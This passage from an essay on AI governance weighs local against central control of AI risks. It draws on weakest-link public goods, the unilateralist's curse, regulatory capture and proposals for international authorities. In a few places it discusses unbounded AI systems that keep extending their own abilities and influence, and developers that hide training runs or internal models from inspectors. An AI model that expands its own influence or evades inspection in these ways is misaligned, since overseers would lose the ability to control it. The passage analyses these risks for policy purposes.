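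Matching grants offer a middle course between local choice and central control. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, explain how a central government can use them to pay a share of what a local government spends. If a third of the benefit of a town's safety testing goes to outsiders, a grant that covers a third of the cost gives the town a reason to do enough testing, and the town still chooses the tests. Agrawal and colleagues also describe models in which neighbouring communities pay one another without central involvement, but they regard these as exceptions. But payments are a poor tool for stopping a release that would earn its developer billions.

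Spillovers can also be a reason to leave decisions to local governments. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* shows that when local governments would spend more than the centre, larger spillovers can favour local choice, because neighbours share the benefit. Similarly, when a state makes developers publish their safety plans, people everywhere can read them. Anyone who wants to preempt such a law has to show that it harms outsiders, not just that it affects them.

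Oates doubts that local governments weaken their rules to compete for business as often as people fear. In the 1980s the Reagan administration handed some environmental duties to the states, and none of the handful of studies of that episode found a cut in spending on pollution control or a decline in environmental quality. Some states even became stricter. But voters breathe much of the pollution that their own state permits, whereas a state that hosts an AI developer collects the taxes while most of the risk from a weapons model falls on people elsewhere. The finding is therefore more reassuring about hospitals and schools than about developers.

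### Safety set by the least careful actor

Some spillovers are worse than the two-community example suggests, because one careless actor can undo everyone else's work. Economists call these weakest-link problems. The economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds the dyke along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest section of dyke and floods everybody.

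Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares the weakest-link case with two others. In one, safety depends on everyone's total effort, as when clinics pool incident reports. In the other, it depends on the best single effort, as when one laboratory finds a flaw and tells the rest how to fix it. In the weakest-link case, the actor with the least to gain from safety, relative to the cost of providing it, determines how safe everyone is.

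His model shows how much damage this can do. Suppose ten developers each hold a model that would be dangerous if stolen, and the chance that no theft occurs is 1 − e^(−*x*), where *x* is the lowest effort any of them makes. A developer that values safety at *v* and pays *c* for each unit of effort wants a chance of 1 − *c*/*v*. Nine careful developers have *c*/*v* = 0.05 and want a 95% chance, but the tenth has *c*/*v* = 0.5 and wants only 50%.

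The result is 50% for all ten, and the nine cut their effort to match the tenth's because anything above that level is wasted. If all ten value safety equally, the best common level is 90.5%. In units of *v*, the nine would together gain about 2.9 by moving to it, and the tenth would lose about 0.4. The tenth will therefore refuse to sign a voluntary agreement unless the others pay it, even though they would gain far more than it would lose.

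Varian also proves that identical developers can reach the best level without a central authority, however many of them there are, which weakens the case for one. The problem comes from differences in care, and it grows with the number of developers only because a larger group is more likely to include a careless one. But the result concerns what is best for the developers, so identical developers who all ignore the harm to the public will agree on a level that is too low.

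Courts cannot always fix a weakest-link problem by making whoever causes an accident pay for it, because everyone has to be careful and a developer that expects full compensation for its losses has little reason to be. Varian shows that a standard of due care can work. Under it, a developer pays only if it took less care than required. Somebody has to set that standard for all developers. A court could set it after an accident, but a developer that causes a pandemic could never pay the damages, so for the largest risks the standard has to be set in advance and backed by other penalties.

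Brooks makes a good objection to the island story in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. A nervous islander can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the border with his neighbour, and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. If two people share a square island equally, his dyke has to be three side-lengths long instead of two. His neighbour can then use the dyke along the border and build only along the rest of the coast, which is two side-lengths. Together they build five side-lengths, whereas a common dyke needs four.

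Local defence on the island thus costs 25% more, which may be worth it to avoid having to agree. Many AI risks can also be handled locally. A hospital that distrusts a chatbot can block it, and a bank can require a second person to approve large payments. But no town can keep out a contagious disease on its own, and few hospitals could defend themselves for long against a very capable hacking model. For each risk, it matters whether careful people can protect themselves at a bearable cost or must rely on even the least careful developer to act safely.

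### One mistaken release among ten

Even careful developers can cause a disaster if any one of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses groups whose members all want to do what is best for everyone. Each member takes an action if they estimate that it would do more good than harm, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

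Suppose ten well-meaning, unbiased developers each have a model whose release would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With a hundred developers, it is over 99%. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm. A developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them, just as Austin could not recall his rabbits.

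Letting every developer block the others' releases is not the remedy. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly opposing the release of a beneficial model.

| Rule for releasing a model | Chance that a harmful model gets out | Chance that a beneficial one stays unreleased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one developer may release it | 40% | Practically zero |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.0003% | 0.006% |
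| All ten must agree | Practically zero | 40% |

Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto as the same problem in reverse. In their example, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution, whether out of national interest or because it sincerely judges the resolution harmful. A world AI authority with the same rule might be unable to act against a dangerous model.

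A majority vote looks far better than either extreme, but only if the developers' mistakes are independent. If all ten developers rely on the same flawed safety test, the chance of a harmful release is 5% under all three rules.

Developers could also avoid much of the unilateralist's curse without a vote. A developer that knows three others face the same choice should recognise that its decision matters only if the other three have held back, and that their restraint is evidence against release. In one version of the model, each of four developers should release only if its estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero, while a lone developer could release at any estimate above zero. This rule requires no communication, but every developer has to follow it, and a company with a profitable AI model has a strong incentive to trust its first estimate.

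*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay from an online rationalist community, replies that society already discourages people from acting alone, often too strongly. It mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It also quotes Bostrom and colleagues, who admit that a rule of conformity might not have done more good than harm over history.

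That is a strong reply to a general rule of deference, but it has little bearing on the weapons model. The essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, though it treats well-meaning individuals as a minor part of the danger there. Other doctors could also ignore Semmelweis when he was wrong. In a comment, one reader suggests, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." An authority over releases could follow this advice by requiring approval for the release while protecting any employee who publicly disagrees with the decision.

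### Competitors who break the rules

Some developers are not well-meaning, and competition may reward them. In their published conversation, Plex and Tang distinguish bounded AI systems, such as Tang's kami, which stay within a limited purpose, from unbounded ones, which keep extending their own abilities and influence. Plex expects companies with unbounded systems to earn more and gradually displace the rest.

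Plex explains this with Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live in comfort on ships run by superintelligent Minds. If the Minds competed for power, those that used fewer resources on their passengers would win over time. If a rule required every ship to carry 100,000 humans, the Minds would comply using as few resources as possible. This does not happen in the novels because the other Minds would unite to stop one that turned cruel. Plex concludes that good behaviour survives only if the top level can punish defectors.

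A small advantage, if it lasts, can let one company overtake the rest. Suppose companies with bounded systems grow by 10% a year and a rival that drops the limits grows by 50%. If the rival starts with 1% of the market, it will be as large as all the others combined in about 15 years. A penalty that cancelled its advantage would prevent this, but no local community can impose one on a company that operates worldwide.

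Tang concedes that a community with excellent rules will lose to an armed rival if nobody can punish the rival, but also hopes that groups can settle their moral disagreements without ever going to the top level. These positions are compatible if the top level enforces a few prohibitions and leaves most questions about values to the levels below. Plex similarly describes the shared aim as a stable system that stops very bad things and leaves people room to flourish.

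Tang and Plex disagree about whether the world could build such a system before it is too late. Tang compares unbounded AI to Freon, a coolant that damaged the ozone layer and was phased out by governments under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Tang argues that if everyone knew bounded systems gave better returns, building unbounded ones would look irresponsible and investors would stay away. Plex thinks unbounded systems would earn more, and that Freon was easy to give up because manufacturers had reasonably good substitutes and switching cost them little.

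Tang replies that the substitutes were not ready. The treaty set a firm deadline, which made companies invest in alternatives that existed but were not yet viable on a large scale. This is a fair correction, and it suggests that a ban on dangerous AI systems need not wait until safe ones are equally good. But it does not answer Plex's other point, that governments have never held back a technology with anything like AI's economic and military importance.

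Tang proposes two layers to deal with defectors. Communities that can defend themselves more easily than others can attack them would adopt the norm first. They would then spread it to areas where attackers have the advantage, and the larger players would enforce it there. The plan requires cooperation only from enough of the large players to police the rest.

Plex answers that defection is a matter of degree. A company can move a little further towards unbounded systems each year, and hiding this is much easier than detecting it. If an inspector has only a 5% chance of catching a violation, the fine has to exceed 20 times the company's gain to deter it. A violation worth $1 billion would need a fine of more than $20 billion, over 50 times what a company would risk by breaking the FRONTIER Act's main rule for a whole year. Gases like Freon escape into air that anyone can sample, but a training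 run leaves fewer traces outside the data centre, so Tang's plan depends on inspectors getting inside.

### Rules on use and the companies that build models

The subsidiarity proposal begins with the people who use AI systems, but its critics object that developers make the most dangerous decisions before those people are involved. A hospital that uses a model has no say in what the developer teaches it, how well the developer guards its weights, or whether it gets internet access during a test. A town's ban on a dangerous model also doesn't protect anyone from a criminal who runs it somewhere else.

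In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues write that few organisations make those earlier decisions. A handful of American and Chinese companies control most AI development, and their research is far better funded than that of universities and governments. LaForge and colleagues consider these companies more powerful than most governments. They add that some harms seem trivial individually and become visible only across a whole society. For example, one post that an algorithm promotes does little to one reader.

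Buyers who act together have some influence over developers, but only over the products they buy. Customers never see a model that a company uses only in its own research, and they cannot threaten to stop buying it.

Concentration also makes central control more practical, because there are only a handful of companies to inspect. That control need not be global at first, since the American and Chinese governments together have authority over most of the companies that matter.

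The table applies these tests to four risks.

| Risk | Who bears most of the harm | Can a careful group protect itself? | Where the decision belongs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A school chatbot does too much of the homework | The school's own pupils | Yes, by changing a setting | School or town |
| A base model underrates chest pain | Patients in many hospitals | Partly, with a nurse's check | Hospital for the check, central regulator for the model |
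| Scammers advertise on a worldwide platform | People where the rules are weakest | Partly, though Taiwan's rule pushed some scams abroad | Countries acting together |
| A model helps someone build a biological weapon | Potentially anyone | Hardly at all | The states where developers work, under a common agreement |

Only the last risk clearly needs an authority that can stop a developer before release. The second risk needs central testing and correction, but hospitals can manage the danger in the meantime.

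### Error, capture and concentrated power

A central authority can be wrong too. Suppose developers need a licence to release a model, and the regulator wrongly approves 5% of harmful ones. If its mistakes are independent of the developers', the chance that a harmful model is released falls from 40% to 2%. If the regulator relies on the developers' own test results, it will tend to repeat their mistakes, and the chance could rise back towards 40%. The regulator's independence and expertise therefore matter more than the licence requirement itself.

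A central authority's mistakes are also hard to undo, partly because there are no other authorities whose results could reveal them. LaForge and colleagues warn that lawmakers who panic about a new AI ability may lock in some features that later prove more dangerous.

A central authority could also be captured by the companies it regulates. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that a single institution gives lobbyists a single target, which makes lobbying cheaper. They mention the complaints of undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But a system of many institutions can also favour the powerful, because large companies, unlike small charities, can send people to every meeting. Both arrangements are vulnerable because there are only a few AI developers to regulate, and most of the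 people who understand the technology work for them or used to.

An authority that can stop any release can also use that power to protect established companies from new competitors or to punish a developer that has annoyed the government. LaForge and colleagues want an authority whose reach crosses borders, but they also want safeguards against concentrated power and public research centres that can examine AI systems independently.

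Rost suggests three conditions for moving power to a higher level: lower levels have shown they cannot do the job, the new power is no wider than that failure justifies, and an effective safeguard stops the power from growing. The third is the hardest to meet. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and expand. Orders that expire unless someone renews them with new evidence, like those in the FRONTIER Act, are a reasonable defence, though a determined government can keep renewing them.

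These dangers are good reasons to keep a central authority's task narrow, but weaker reasons to have no central authority for the weapons model, because that would also concentrate power in whichever developer is most optimistic or least careful.

### Should there be a world authority?

Cihon and colleagues asked in 2020 whether one global institution should govern AI, and looked for lessons in trade, climate and arms control. They found two considerations in favour, two against, and two that depend on how governments design the institution. The last column of the table applies these considerations to today's international AI bodies.

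| Consideration | Does it favour one central body? | Experience in other fields | International AI bodies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political power | Yes | Environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO) | United Nations (UN) bodies can advise and convene, but not compel |
| Efficiency and participation | Yes | Hundreds of environmental agreements strain countries with few diplomats | Many separate forums, each needing staff and AI experts |
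| Slowness and brittleness | No | A round of tariff talks took 8 months for 19 countries in 1947, and 91 months for 125 from 1986 | Seven years from a first proposal for a scientific panel to a UN decision to create one |
| Breadth versus depth | No | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join | UN bodies are broad and shallow; a smaller network of institutes tests models jointly |
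| Forum shopping, or choosing the most favourable venue | Depends on design | Campaigners left a slow forum and won a landmine ban in another | China has proposed a new organisation, while the United States promoted the network of institutes |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade treaties merged into the WTO, but only after decades | Loose and mostly voluntary |

Canada and France made the first proposal in the third row in 2018. The United States blocked it in 2019 at the G7, a group of rich democracies, and the talks moved to the OECD, a larger group of mostly wealthy countries. In 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a forum for governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

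The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists many other efforts. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, has a recommendation on AI ethics, the International Telecommunication Union runs a yearly summit, and an international network of AI safety institutes works on joint tests of frontier models. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The conference wants a system centred on the UN, which is close to China's official position, and many contributors to its report work for Chinese companies and institutes.

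Cihon and colleagues recommend watching three things before deciding to centralise: whether the bodies contradict one another, help one another, and fill gaps without being told to. The evidence on contradiction is mixed. Most of the bodies endorse similar principles, but the World Internet Conference complains that export controls and technology blockades leave less room for cooperation, while the United States sees the same controls as a matter of security.

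Cooperation works best in testing and monitoring. The institutes can compare results, and the OECD keeps a shared count of AI incidents, which rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Better reporting may account for an unknown part of that increase. No single country could do this work as well alone, and it requires countries to give up little power.

The bodies on the conference's list are worst at filling gaps. None of them can enter a developer's laboratory, order the developer to delay a release or fine it for refusing. The European Commission has some of these powers, but only over the European market, so a developer could withdraw from Europe and release its model elsewhere. By the test that Cihon and colleagues proposed, the current patchwork is adequate for sharing knowledge but plainly inadequate for dealing with the weapons model.

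The need for a central authority on some risks does not mean that governments should found a powerful world agency now. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it would block better efforts without achieving much itself. A body that every country could join would probably have to be weak, and the countries that lead in AI have the most reason to resist a strong one.

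One proposal is to start with narrow agreements among a critical mass of countries, those whose participation matters most. Other members and subjects can be added later, and clauses that expire or require renegotiation keep the agreements up to date. For models that could help build weapons of mass destruction, an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the leading developers. This resembles Tang's plan for large players to enforce a norm before everyone has accepted it.

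The Montreal Protocol's history supports the approach but also shows how it can go wrong. The treaty encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Cihon and colleagues blame the lack of any authority to resolve conflicts between the ozone and climate treaties. A narrow AI agreement could backfire similarly, for instance by pushing developers to keep dangerous models for internal use, where outsiders have even less oversight of them.

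A two-country agreement would also leave out most of the people at risk. The UN's scientific panel could give them evidence about what the two powers are doing, but not a vote on it. Each country would need a way to inspect the other's laboratories, since a government can hide a training run at least as easily as a company can.
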